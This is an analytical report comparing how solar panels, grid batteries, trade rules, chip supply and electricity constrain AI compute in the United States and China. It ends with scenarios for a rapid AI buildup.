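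China's polysilicon output still rose, from about 90,000 tonnes a month in the first half of the year to 120,400 tonnes in September. Producers planned to cut this to about 105,000 tonnes in October, and Yicai reports that some plants in the southwest had stopped. Mandatory energy standards that take effect on January 1, 2027 may do more to reduce supply. Analysts told Yicai the standards could force out 20–30% of capacity.

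This idle capacity would be useful in an emergency. Chinese factories made 310 GW of panels in the first half of 2025 and 201 GW in the first half of 2026, so their annual rate was about 220 GW higher a year earlier. Polysilicon makers also had about 522,000 tonnes in stock at the end of July, enough for 260 GW of panels.

Panel lines could probably restart within weeks if their owners could rehire workers and get enough glass and silver paste. Polysilicon plants would take longer to restart, but the stockpile would cover the delay. Plants that close permanently in 2027 would be much harder to bring back. Still, if China lost 30% of its panel capacity, the remaining 840 GW would be about twice its current output.

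### Grid batteries

Nearly all new grid batteries are lithium-ion, with a lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathode and a graphite anode. LFP cells are cheap, last for thousands of charges and are less likely to catch fire than some other kinds. They are also heavier, but weight matters little in a battery that stays in one place. Manufacturers coat metal foil with the two materials, wind or stack the coated foils with a separator between them, and add a liquid electrolyte. Other factories install thousands of finished cells in a steel container with cooling, fire protection and controls.

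| Step | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Refined lithium | about 70% of world output | a few percent at most |
| LFP cathode material | over 95% of world output | very small |
| Graphite anode material | over 90% of world output | one sizable plant, enough for about 10 GWh a year |
| Cells for storage | about 600 GWh made in 2025 | capacity of about 20 GWh a year at the start of 2026 |
| Finished systems | several hundred GWh a year | capacity of about 70 GWh a year at the start of 2026 |

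These are rough industry estimates, and both countries have expanded since, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. American factories could assemble all of the roughly 57 GWh of batteries the country was installing each year by the third quarter of 2026, but could make only about a third of the cells.

American battery cell production may be growing quickly. The country's electric car battery factories can make more than 200 GWh of cells a year, and many have been underused since the federal tax credit for buyers ended in September 2025. Three South Korean companies, LG Energy Solution, Samsung SDI and SK On, are converting some of their lines to make storage batteries. LG alone was aiming for about 50 GWh a year in North America by the end of 2026. Like American-made solar panels, though, these cells would still depend on imports, because they need LFP cathode material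 and graphite, most of which comes from China.

Chinese battery factories have less spare capacity than Chinese solar factories. Several of the largest storage cell makers were running at or near full capacity in late 2025. To make more cells in an emergency, they would have to build new plants, which takes about a year in China, or convert lines that now supply electric cars. Converting lines could add a lot of output, since China made about 1,750 GWh of lithium-ion batteries for all purposes in 2025.

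### Panels and batteries for 1 gigawatt

Suppose a data center in southern Arizona or Nevada draws 1 GW day and night, or 24 GWh a day. The calculation below sizes the system for an average day in December, when the sun is weakest. It assumes that:

- 1 GW of panels on mounts that follow the sun produces 4 GWh on such a day, compared with 5.7 GWh on an average day of the year.
- The panels run the data center directly for 8 hours, and batteries run it for the other 16.
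- The batteries return 88% of the electricity they take in.

The panels have to supply 8 GWh directly and put 18.2 GWh into the batteries, so that 16 GWh comes out. That is 26.2 GWh in total:

26.2 GWh ÷ 4 GWh per GW = 6.5 GW of panels

Rounding up to 7 GW allows for some cloud. The batteries have to deliver 16 GWh a night, and 20 GWh leaves room for aging and a cloudy morning. This system would probably supply around 97% of the site's electricity over a year. Backup generators or the grid would supply the rest, mostly after several cloudy days in a row. About a third of what the panels could produce would be surplus, nearly all of it outside winter.

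The system needs 7 GW of solar, more than the 4.5 GW that would match a 1 GW load over a full year, because it has to work in December. Panel makers quote direct-current output, which is usually higher than the alternating-current figure for a finished solar farm.

| Share of one year's output or capacity | 7 GW of panels | 20 GWh of batteries |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.7% of output | about 3% of storage cell output |
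| United States, including assembly of imported parts | 14% of output | about 30% of capacity |
| United States, thin-film panels and American cells only | 50% of output | about 100% of capacity |

Ten such sites, which together roughly match the average power draw of American AI in 2025, would take 17% of China's current panel output and a third of its storage cell output. They would take about 16 months of all American panel production and ten years of American storage cell production at early-2026 capacity. Batteries are the tighter limit in both countries. China could make the additional panels in factories that are now idle.

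### Tariffs, ownership rules and export controls

The United States has kept most Chinese panels out for more than a decade. In August 2026 it also set minimum prices for polysilicon and everything made from it, from any country. President Trump acted under Section 232, a law that allows import restrictions on national security grounds. Groom and Alper reported that the aim was to support the chip and solar supply chains needed to compete with China on AI and energy.

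| | US minimum price | Chinese price, August 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon, per kilogram | $21 | about $4.90 | 4.3 |
| Cells, per watt | $0.22 | $0.04 | 5.6 |
| Panels, per watt | $0.38 | $0.11 | 3.6 |

The minimum prices took effect on December 4, along with a 15% tariff on most products made from polysilicon. The Chinese prices come from SMM's *US Finalizes Section 232 Measures on Polysilicon* (2026) and exclude shipping, but shipping is a small part of the price difference.

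An importer who buys a panel for $0.25 per watt and can document that it will sell for at least the $0.38 minimum pays the $0.13 difference plus the 15% tariff, bringing the total cost to about $0.42 per watt. The rules in Joule Post's *US Solar Module Price Floor Hits US$0.38 per Watt* (2026) imply that an importer without the documents owes the full $0.38 as a duty and pays about $0.67 in total. Panels from China also face a 50% tariff under an older trade law, and the law firm Troutman says the combined duties could exceed 65%.

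AI companies can afford these costs. Panels for the 1 GW site would cost about $2.8 billion at $0.40 per watt, which is roughly $2 billion more than at Chinese prices but still small compared with the cost of the data center.

The measures might not produce many wafer factories. Europe set a minimum price for Chinese panels in 2013 and still lost most of its industry. Bernreuter Research's *US Section 232 solar import hurdles* attributes this to late action, a tight import cap and the lack of any policy to support manufacturers. The United States does support manufacturers. It pays tax credits for each wafer, cell and panel, and it lets companies that commit to new factories import some goods without the new duties while they build. But American polysilicon makers have lost their largest market. China extended its duties on American polysilicon for another five years from January 2026, according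 to PV Tech's *China implements anti-dumping duties on US and South Korean solar-grade polysilicon*.

Tariffs on batteries are lower. The main tariff on Chinese grid batteries rose from 7.5% to 25% in January 2026, and an ordinary duty of 3.4% is added to that. Other tariffs on Chinese goods have changed repeatedly, so the total depends on when a shipment arrives.

The tax rules on foreign suppliers may matter more. The July 2025 budget law denies clean energy credits to projects that buy too much from "prohibited foreign entities", mainly companies that the Chinese government or Chinese owners control. The test is a ratio:

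(total cost of equipment − cost from prohibited entities) ÷ total cost of equipment

To qualify for the federal tax credit, a battery project that starts construction in 2026 needs at least 55% non-Chinese content by cost. The minimum rises in steps to 75% for projects that start after 2029, and for solar it rises from 40% to 60% over the same period. Cells are the most expensive part of a battery system, so a project with Chinese cells will struggle to qualify. Chinese companies can't easily avoid the rule by licensing their technology to an American factory, because the rule also covers licenses that give them effective control. But a project that fails loses only the credit, usually worth about 30% of its cost, so a company in a hurry could buy Chinese batteries and go without it.

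From October 2027, security rules will bar the U.S. Defense Department from buying batteries from six Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD, the world's two largest battery makers.

China also restricts battery-related exports. It has required licenses to export battery-grade graphite since December 2023, and in July 2025 it limited the transfer of technology for making LFP cathodes. In October 2025 it announced license requirements for high-performance batteries, several cathode and anode materials, and the machines that wind cells and fill them with electrolyte. The machines may matter most, since many new American factories use Chinese equipment. China suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026, as part of a trade truce. Exporters now need those licenses unless the two governments have extended the suspension.

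### Could the United States manage without China?

A cutoff of solar panels or batteries would be less damaging than a cutoff of fuel, because installed panels would keep working for decades and batteries for about 15 years. China could slow the growth of American solar power but couldn't switch off what is already installed, unless someone could tamper with the control equipment.

The United States buys its panels mainly from countries other than China, and its imports have been shifting from finished panels to the cells used to make them. SMM reports that American imports of silicon panels fell from 54.3 GW in 2024 to 33.0 GW in 2025, while imports of cells rose from 13.9 GW to 21.8 GW. India alone now has 233 GW of panel manufacturing capacity and sells some panels for about $0.14 per watt before American duties.

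But India is also the largest buyer of Chinese wafers, and Indonesia is the largest buyer of Chinese cells. China makes well over 90% of the world's wafers, so a panel from a third country usually depends on China at some stage of production. American trade policy is also restricting imports from third countries. The new minimum prices apply to every country, and in early 2026 the Commerce Department set preliminary duties on panels and cells from India, Indonesia and Laos.

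Panels are technically easy to stockpile because they keep for years in a warehouse. At $0.14 per watt, 50 GW of panels, enough for about seven of the 1 GW sites, would cost about $7 billion before duties. The US government has so far discouraged stockpiling. In *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026), the White House threatened to restrict imports by any company that stockpiled before December 4, and in September the Commerce Department limited polysilicon imports to discourage stockpiling. *Anti-stockpiling rules ‘critical’ ahead of Section 232 tariffs on polysilicon imports* (Casey, 2026) quotes an American cell maker calling this step "critical" to making the minimum prices work. The government could reverse the policy in a day if it wanted a national reserve, but it would need to do so while China was still selling.

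Battery materials store better than finished batteries, which slowly lose capacity and need occasional charging. Enough LFP and graphite for 100 GWh of batteries would weigh about 330,000 tonnes and might cost around $2 billion, which is little compared with AI spending. This stockpile would be useful only if the United States had the factories to turn it into cells, and factories at that scale are probably a year or two away.

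The argument that the United States is vulnerable is therefore stronger for batteries than for panels. If China stopped selling both today, First Solar would make enough panels for about two of the 1 GW sites a year, but American graphite would be enough for the batteries at only half a site.

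## Whether chips or power limits each country's AI compute today

Turbines, transformers and batteries add to AI compute only where chips are ready to use the power. A simple model puts the two inputs together:

compute = performance per chip × the smaller of (chips available) and (site power ÷ power per chip)

The power a site needs per chip includes power for everything around the chip. Epoch AI calculates the total for Nvidia's GB200 systems in three steps. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone, because it also contains ordinary processors and networking. Switches and other computing equipment outside the servers add 14%. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add another 40% when the site runs at full load. Multiplying the three factors gives 2.44, so a GPU that draws 1.2 kW needs about 2.9 kW of site power.

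At that rate, a 1 GW site can run about 340,000 GPUs. A company with 500,000 GPUs would have to leave 160,000 switched off until it found more power. One with 200,000 would use less than 0.6 GW, so a bigger grid connection wouldn't increase its compute.

A chip's energy efficiency matters far more when power is the limit than when chips are. A company short of power can double its compute by switching to chips that do twice as much per watt. If it is short of chips instead, inefficient chips raise its electricity bill, but it can still run all of them at full performance.

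If China obtained a million AI chips that needed 2 kW each, they would draw 2 GW. The power plants China added in 2025 should leave an average of about 67 GW for data centers after meeting growth in other demand, so the chips would use about 3% of that surplus.

The model works best for a single site, since a chip in Virginia can't use a spare megawatt in Texas unless its owner moves the chip there. It also leaves out data center construction, which has caused some of the American delays.

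### How many chips China gets

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same rated computing performance. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million, about 26 times as many.

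High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds Huawei back most in 2026. HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor, so that data can reach it quickly. Three South Korean and American companies make nearly all of it, and China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce it in quantity. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's output follows the memory:

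| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

A third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the older stock this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, also identifies memory as the constraint. It estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for 250,000–300,000 chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000.

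The processors themselves are a smaller problem for now. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the process Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's next GPU. SMIC can still make older designs in large numbers, but Huawei also relied on TSMC until recently. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei got around American sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

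Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips. They compete with Huawei for much of the same manufacturing capacity and memory, so counting their chips raises China's total but doesn't eliminate the shortage.

### Export rules and smuggling

The United States has required licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and later extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications for Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. It kept the presumption of denial for the newer Blackwell chips.

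Washington's decision to allow H200 sales to China could matter more than anything Huawei does in the next two years. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. That would be over three times Huawei's 2026 output. Deliveries appear to have been slow. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that import licenses for Nvidia chips had taken a long time, and Beijing has discouraged some purchases to protect its own chipmakers. Part of China's chip shortage therefore comes from Beijing's own policy, which it could quickly drop in an emergency if Washington still allowed the sales.

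Chinese companies have also bought chips through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. According to Wing, the Commerce Department closed this route for new purchases on May 31, 2026, by requiring a license for any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer is located.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers supplied China with 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of all the AI compute in the country, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics offer some support for this estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $35,000 for each GPU and its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy some 90,000 GPUs, a seventh of the median estimate. Either the rest came by other routes or the median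 is too high.

Patel and colleagues described how Samsung HBM also reached China. A distributor sold the memory to a chip design company, which had it attached to a cheap processor. The American ban covered loose HBM but allowed finished chips below a certain performance, so the package could legally go to China. Buyers there could then melt the weak solder and remove the memory.

### Each country's share of world compute

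Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly counted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States in May 2025.

China's share of new compute is probably smaller still, because Nvidia's rivals are growing too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

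Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the data center Elon Musk's company built in Tennessee. Horinger is in one of China's national computing hubs, where wind and solar farms already produce more electricity than the grid can take.

### The power all these chips would need

The best available figure for how much power Huawei's chips use in practice also comes from Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of Horinger's computing equipment at 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. Adding 40% for cooling and losses brings this to 2.9 kW.

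At that rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output needs about 2.6 GW. If all the other Chinese designers together matched Huawei, the total would be 5.2 GW. Three million H200s, at roughly 1.3 kW each with overhead, would add another 4 GW. All these chips would need about 9 GW, or about a seventh of the 67 GW that China's 2025 power plants left over. China is likely to get far fewer chips than this in one year.

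Huawei hardware needs 2.9 kW per H100-equivalent, so 67 GW could run about 23 million H100-equivalents of it. That is as much compute as Nvidia will ship worldwide in 2026, and 26 times what Huawei will make.

China is short of modern chips in large connected groups. Its data centers had only 20–30% utilization in 2025, which would be surprising if all chips were scarce, but many of those sites were small or had older chips. A company can't train a large model on a few hundred mismatched processors at each of many scattered sites. Bad planning also caused some of China's compute problem in 2025, so better chips alone would not have solved it.

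### Computing per watt

Patel and colleagues compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 in April 2025. Huawei made up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its system links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's has 72 GPUs in a single rack.

| | Huawei system ÷ Nvidia system |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3 |
| Calculations per second | 1.7 |
| Power | 4.1 |
| Power per calculation | 2.5 |
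| Power per unit of memory bandwidth | 1.9 |
| Power per unit of memory capacity | 1.2 |

*Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, put the Huawei system's power per calculation at 2.3 times Nvidia's instead of 2.5. The higher number follows from the other figures now on SemiAnalysis's page. Huawei's system uses 4.1 times as much power and does 300 quadrillion calculations a second to Nvidia's 180 quadrillion, and 4.1 divided by the ratio of those speeds is 2.5.

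The result is the same at Horinger a year and a half later. A GB200 GPU is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and accounts for about 2.1 kW of the computing equipment's power use. That is 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 kW at Horinger. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI based its Horinger estimate partly on the known efficiency of Huawei's chips, along with satellite images of the cooling equipment.

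Nvidia says that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt. If that held for every kind of work, a Rubin site would get about 13 times as much from a megawatt as Horinger does, but chipmakers usually choose tasks that favor the new product. Huawei plans to double performance per chip in each of its next two generations. Most of that gain has to come from larger chips and more silicon in each package, because SMIC's next process packs transistors only about 20% more densely. More silicon draws more power, so performance per watt should improve much less than performance per chip.

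Comparing chips by their specifications probably understates the gap, because Nvidia's software keeps its chips busier. But some AI work depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory. To generate a long answer, for example, a chip has to read the model's parameters again and again. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950DT may equal Nvidia's B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar.

### What electricity costs in the two countries

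Published Chinese electricity prices for AI vary widely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in November 2025 that power there was "free". Other accounts give prices of about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average Chinese factory pays roughly 8 or 9 cents, close to the American average.

The figures describe different customers. The average includes grid charges and factories on the crowded east coast. Data centers in Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou pay less even before subsidies because they are near the power plants. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in these provinces had begun to subsidize data centers that use Chinese chips, cutting their power bills by up to half. The subsidized price was about 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 cents, compared with 9.1 cents for industrial customers in the United States. Prices near 3 cents are plausible for a site with a long-term contract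 beside a wind or solar farm, but not for a typical data center. Huang, who was arguing for looser export rules, exaggerated when he called the power "free".

The subsidies exist because Chinese chips use electricity inefficiently. According to the same report, companies had complained that domestic chips needed 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same amount of text. That gap is smaller than the factor of 2.5 because Nvidia made the H20 by weakening an older chip to comply with export rules.

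About 9 cents per kilowatt-hour is a fair average price for electricity in the United States, but large data centers often negotiate less. Against that average, Chinese electricity would have to cost about 3.6 cents for Huawei's chips to match Nvidia's electricity cost per calculation. China's subsidized price of 5.6 cents closes roughly 60% of the gap between 9 and 3.6 cents, and the best contracts in western China close all of it.

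### Electricity's share of the cost

Cheaper electricity does not lower the price of the hardware. The table compares the costs of one H100-equivalent running continuously for five years in each country. For the American site, it uses Huang's estimate, reported by The Information, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. For the Chinese site, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of $6.4 billion for Horinger.

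| Per H100-equivalent | Nvidia GB200, United States | Huawei, Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 1.2 kW | 2.9 kW |
| Chips and buildings | about $60,000 | about $79,000 |
| The same, per hour | $1.37 | $1.80 |
| Electricity per hour at 9 cents | $0.11 | $0.26 |
| Electricity per hour at 5.6 cents | – | $0.16 |

Even free electricity would save Huawei's customer only 26 cents an hour, while the hardware costs over 40 cents an hour more. At Horinger, the drop in the electricity price from 9 to 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour saves the operator about $70 million a year, which helps but is small next to $6.4 billion. Free power also can't increase the number of chips produced, so its main effect is to make companies more willing to accept Huawei's chips when they would prefer Nvidia's.

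In the United States, electricity is roughly 6–8% of the cost of AI compute. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one gigawatt running all year costs $790 million. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel and his host put the rent for a gigawatt of AI compute at $10–13 billion a year. Patel's figures for a single chip give a similar share, about 9%. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, including 12 cents for electricity at the same price. A study described by HEC Paris estimates that American data centers will pay about $85 billion a year for electricity in 2035. Spread over the 113 GW of planned capacity counted in the study, this would be $750 million per gigawatt.

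If an AI company paid three times the normal price for power, as it might for off-grid solar in a cloudy place, its total costs would therefore rise by only about 12–16%. Much of the argument about whether the United States is short of power depends on this number.

### Is power the American limit?

Epoch AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, have given opposite answers on whether chips or power limits AI compute. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) calls electricity the tightest limit on American computing power. It argues that even access to the best chips is a secondary concern, because the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity to run the chips they already have.

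CSIS estimates that American firm capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk, even though nameplate capacity has grown by 172 GW. The new plants were largely wind and solar, and many of the closed ones burned coal. CSIS counted only the share of each plant type's capacity that PJM treats as firm: 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. It concludes that there is "effectively no 'spare capacity'" nationally, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of firm supply in the same region.

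The first half of the argument is sound, though PJM's percentages don't suit every region, as CSIS itself notes. The conclusion doesn't follow, because demand was also flat over most of the same period, so flat supply need not have used up the margin. NERC's figures for a normal summer in 2026 still showed room for about 96 GW of new load across Texas and most of the country east of the Rockies.

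Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), by Anson Ho and three colleagues, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky explains the reasoning in Epoch AI's later overview of AI energy use. Power is cheap compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can also pay high prices for power, which should draw out more supply. Developers can install gas turbines on site, as xAI did when it opened its first Memphis data center in 122 days, or build solar with batteries. They can also cut their demand at peak times and use the spare capacity that the Duke study found on the existing grid. Ostrovsky adds that American demand was flat during the two decades when generation hardly grew, so the stagnation doesn't prove that the country is unable to build.

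CSIS and Epoch AI agree on more than their titles suggest. Both say that developers care far more about getting power quickly than about its price. CSIS uses xAI's expensive rented generators as an example, and Epoch AI argues that the same episode shows that money solves the problem. They disagree mainly about how fast extra spending produces extra electricity.

The supply of gas turbines responds slowly to higher spending, because a buyer can pay to move up the queue but manufacturers can't quickly make more turbine blades. Solar with batteries and flexible demand can respond sooner. Epoch AI's case therefore gets stronger the further ahead a company plans. A company that bought its chips before it had a site is in the position that CSIS describes.

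The scale of American demand also suggests that power is a significant constraint. At 1.4 kW per GPU and Epoch AI's overhead factor, the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is making in 2026 need about 20 GW of site power. If 72% of them go to the United States, those chips need more than 14 GW, not counting Google's and Amazon's chips. Patel expected the United States to add roughly 20 GW of AI capacity during the year. The American power plants that opened in 2025 left an average of about 6.5 GW for data centers. The rest has to come from running existing plants longer, on-site generators, and the plants now opening.

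### What has held up American data centers

The best-known report of idle chips came from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. He said in a November 2025 interview that the supply of chips was no longer his problem. He had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in because he lacked "warm shells", finished buildings with power and cooling. A shell can be late because of the grid, the builders or an ordinary delay in delivering switchgear, so his remark doesn't prove a power shortage, although people often quote it as proof.

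The cause of the delay is clearer in other cases. Bloomberg reported that two new 48 MW data centers in Santa Clara, California, were standing empty that same month because the city's utility could not yet supply them with power. Weather, not a power shortage, delayed a site in Denton, Texas, that the cloud company CoreWeave was preparing for OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal found that rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete, which set the project back about 60 days.

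NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* makes the broadest claim for 2026, that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centers planned for the year faced delay or cancellation, and that power hardware such as transformers was the bottleneck. The delays are believable, but the hardware explanation needs more care because the article doesn't separate late projects from speculative ones that never had a customer. It also says that AEP Ohio has paused all new data center connections, which seems out of date because the utility got new terms for them in 2025.

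Works in Progress and a speaker in an AEI discussion both attribute the power shortage to the grid rather than to power plants. The AEI speaker said that grid capacity is scarce in some places and plentiful in others, but prices barely reflect the difference, so customers keep applying to connect where the lines are full. On this view, some of the shortage would go away if data centers moved, and many have. CSIS expected 29 states to more than double their data center capacity.

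Chips have been short as well. Epoch AI found that the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025 was advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC joins processors and memory. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Buyers have evidently found sites for most of their chips, because they would have slowed their orders if large numbers were sitting in warehouses. Instead, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. Chips become roughly 40% more efficient each year, so the electric power that each year's new chips need has been growing by about 80% a year.

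Rental prices partly support this too. Patel had seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at $2.40 an hour, though the chips were already two years old. He also said that Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were all late with some of their data centers. High rents mean that installed compute is scarce, but a shortage of either chips or places to put them could cause that. Both shortages probably existed in 2026. Nvidia could sell all the chips it made, and some companies, including Microsoft, had at times run out of powered buildings.

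Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* lists chips, sites, grid connections, economics and politics as possible limits, but leaves open which one applies. That seems too cautious at the national level, because the United States is far closer to its power limit than China is. An extra gigawatt at a finished American site would be powering chips within months, while in China it would mostly add to the wind and solar power that already goes to waste.

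Financing has delayed AI compute less than many people expected. The Information's account of a panel with three cloud companies calls capital the real bottleneck, but those companies have to borrow heavily to grow. The largest AI developers have had an easier time raising money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centers that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors lent $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of buildings.

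Suppliers made this possible by promising to cover some of the losses. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the TPU loans, most of which pay 5.75% interest. Lenders without the guarantee, who also agreed to be repaid after the others, asked for 8.5%. A company whose revenue grew fivefold in five months can afford even the higher rate. It would be much harder to afford if growth stopped, because the TPU leases run for five years regardless of demand for the compute.

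## Which limit would bind in a takeoff

If an input takes longer to build than a takeoff lasts, companies can reallocate the existing supply but can't add to it. The input that runs short first therefore depends largely on the length of the takeoff, and it can differ between China and the United States.

### Build times and the length of the takeoff

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long it takes to build data centers, large power plants and chip factories. The table combines those estimates with the waits for turbines, solar farms and transmission lines in the two countries.

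| Input | Time to build | One-year takeoff | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI data center | 1–3 years | only sites already under construction | can grow | can grow |
| Solar with batteries | about 2 years | fixed | can grow | can grow |
| Coal plant, China | 2–3 years | fixed | can grow | can grow |
| Gas plant, United States | 3–5 years for the turbine alone | fixed | mostly fixed | can grow |
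| Major upgrade of a chip factory | about 2 years | fixed | can grow | can grow |
| New advanced chip factory | 4–5 years | fixed | fixed | can grow |
| Long transmission line, China | about 4 years | fixed | fixed | can grow |
| Long transmission line, United States | 4–8 years, sometimes far more | fixed | fixed | can grow |

In a one-year takeoff, nearly all the data centers that open would be ones that builders had already started. Epoch AI assumes about 150 days between finishing a data center's roof and switching on its first computers, so a building with a roof at the start of the year would probably open in time. Most new sites would open too late. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to 3.6 years from construction to operation. xAI was an exception, taking 122 days in Memphis, but it started with an empty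 factory.

Three years is long enough to build data centers, solar farms and Chinese coal plants, and to re-equip existing chip factories. A company that already has a place in the turbine queue could also finish an American gas plant in that time, but a new customer might get its turbine just as the takeoff ended.

China is known to build power plants and power lines faster than the United States, but it doesn't seem to build data centers faster. Huawei cleared land at Horinger in October 2023 and had its first building running 20 months later, in June 2025. Epoch AI puts the average there at about two years per building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites, most of them American, go from empty land to operation in under two years. Huawei may have been waiting for chips, so Horinger might not show how fast China could build.

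Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning and use. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a purchase of tens of thousands takes about six months, and a $300 billion order could require new chip factories. Investors who want to see returns before the next expansion would also wait longer each time. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

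### How fast AI's power demand is growing

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center had grown about 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. The record for computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months (Epoch AI). Together, these rates imply that compute per watt rose by a little over 40% a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of how fast chip efficiency improves.

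The largest site in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of power for computing equipment. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, the largest figure in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At that rate, the largest site's power would double in about 16 months. To keep doubling every ten months, some company would need a site of about 3,600 MW by that quarter and would have to start building it almost immediately.

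Forecasts for training runs point to similar growth. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the power industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, found that the largest training runs drew 100–150 MW each in 2025. It calculated future growth from three trends:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in training time)

Training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year. If energy efficiency improves by 33% a year and training runs get 10% longer each year, the power a run needs grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10), or about 2.9-fold a year. If those rates are 52% and 20%, it grows 2.3-fold. These growth rates lead to a forecast of 4–16 GW for the largest single run in 2030 (Epoch AI). The forecast covers only demand, not whether anyone could supply that much power.

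The same work found it plausible that American AI would have more than 50 GW of capacity by 2030. That estimate now looks low. It assumed about 5 GW in the United States and about 10 GW worldwide in mid-2025, but Epoch AI later counted about 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025.

### Doubling every year

Suppose American AI starts with a load of 20 GW, roughly its capacity at the end of 2025, Chinese AI starts with 5 GW, and both loads double every year. That growth is only slightly faster than the present trend, since the power that each year's new chips need has been growing by about 80% a year.

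| End of year | US load | Added that year | Added since the start | China's load | Added that year | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 GW | 20 | 20 | 10 GW | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 80 GW | 40 | 60 | 20 GW | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 160 GW | 80 | 140 | 40 GW | 20 | 35 |
| 4 | 320 GW | 160 | 300 | 80 GW | 40 | 75 |
| 5 | – | – | – | 160 GW | 80 | 155 |
| 6 | – | – | – | 320 GW | 160 | 315 |

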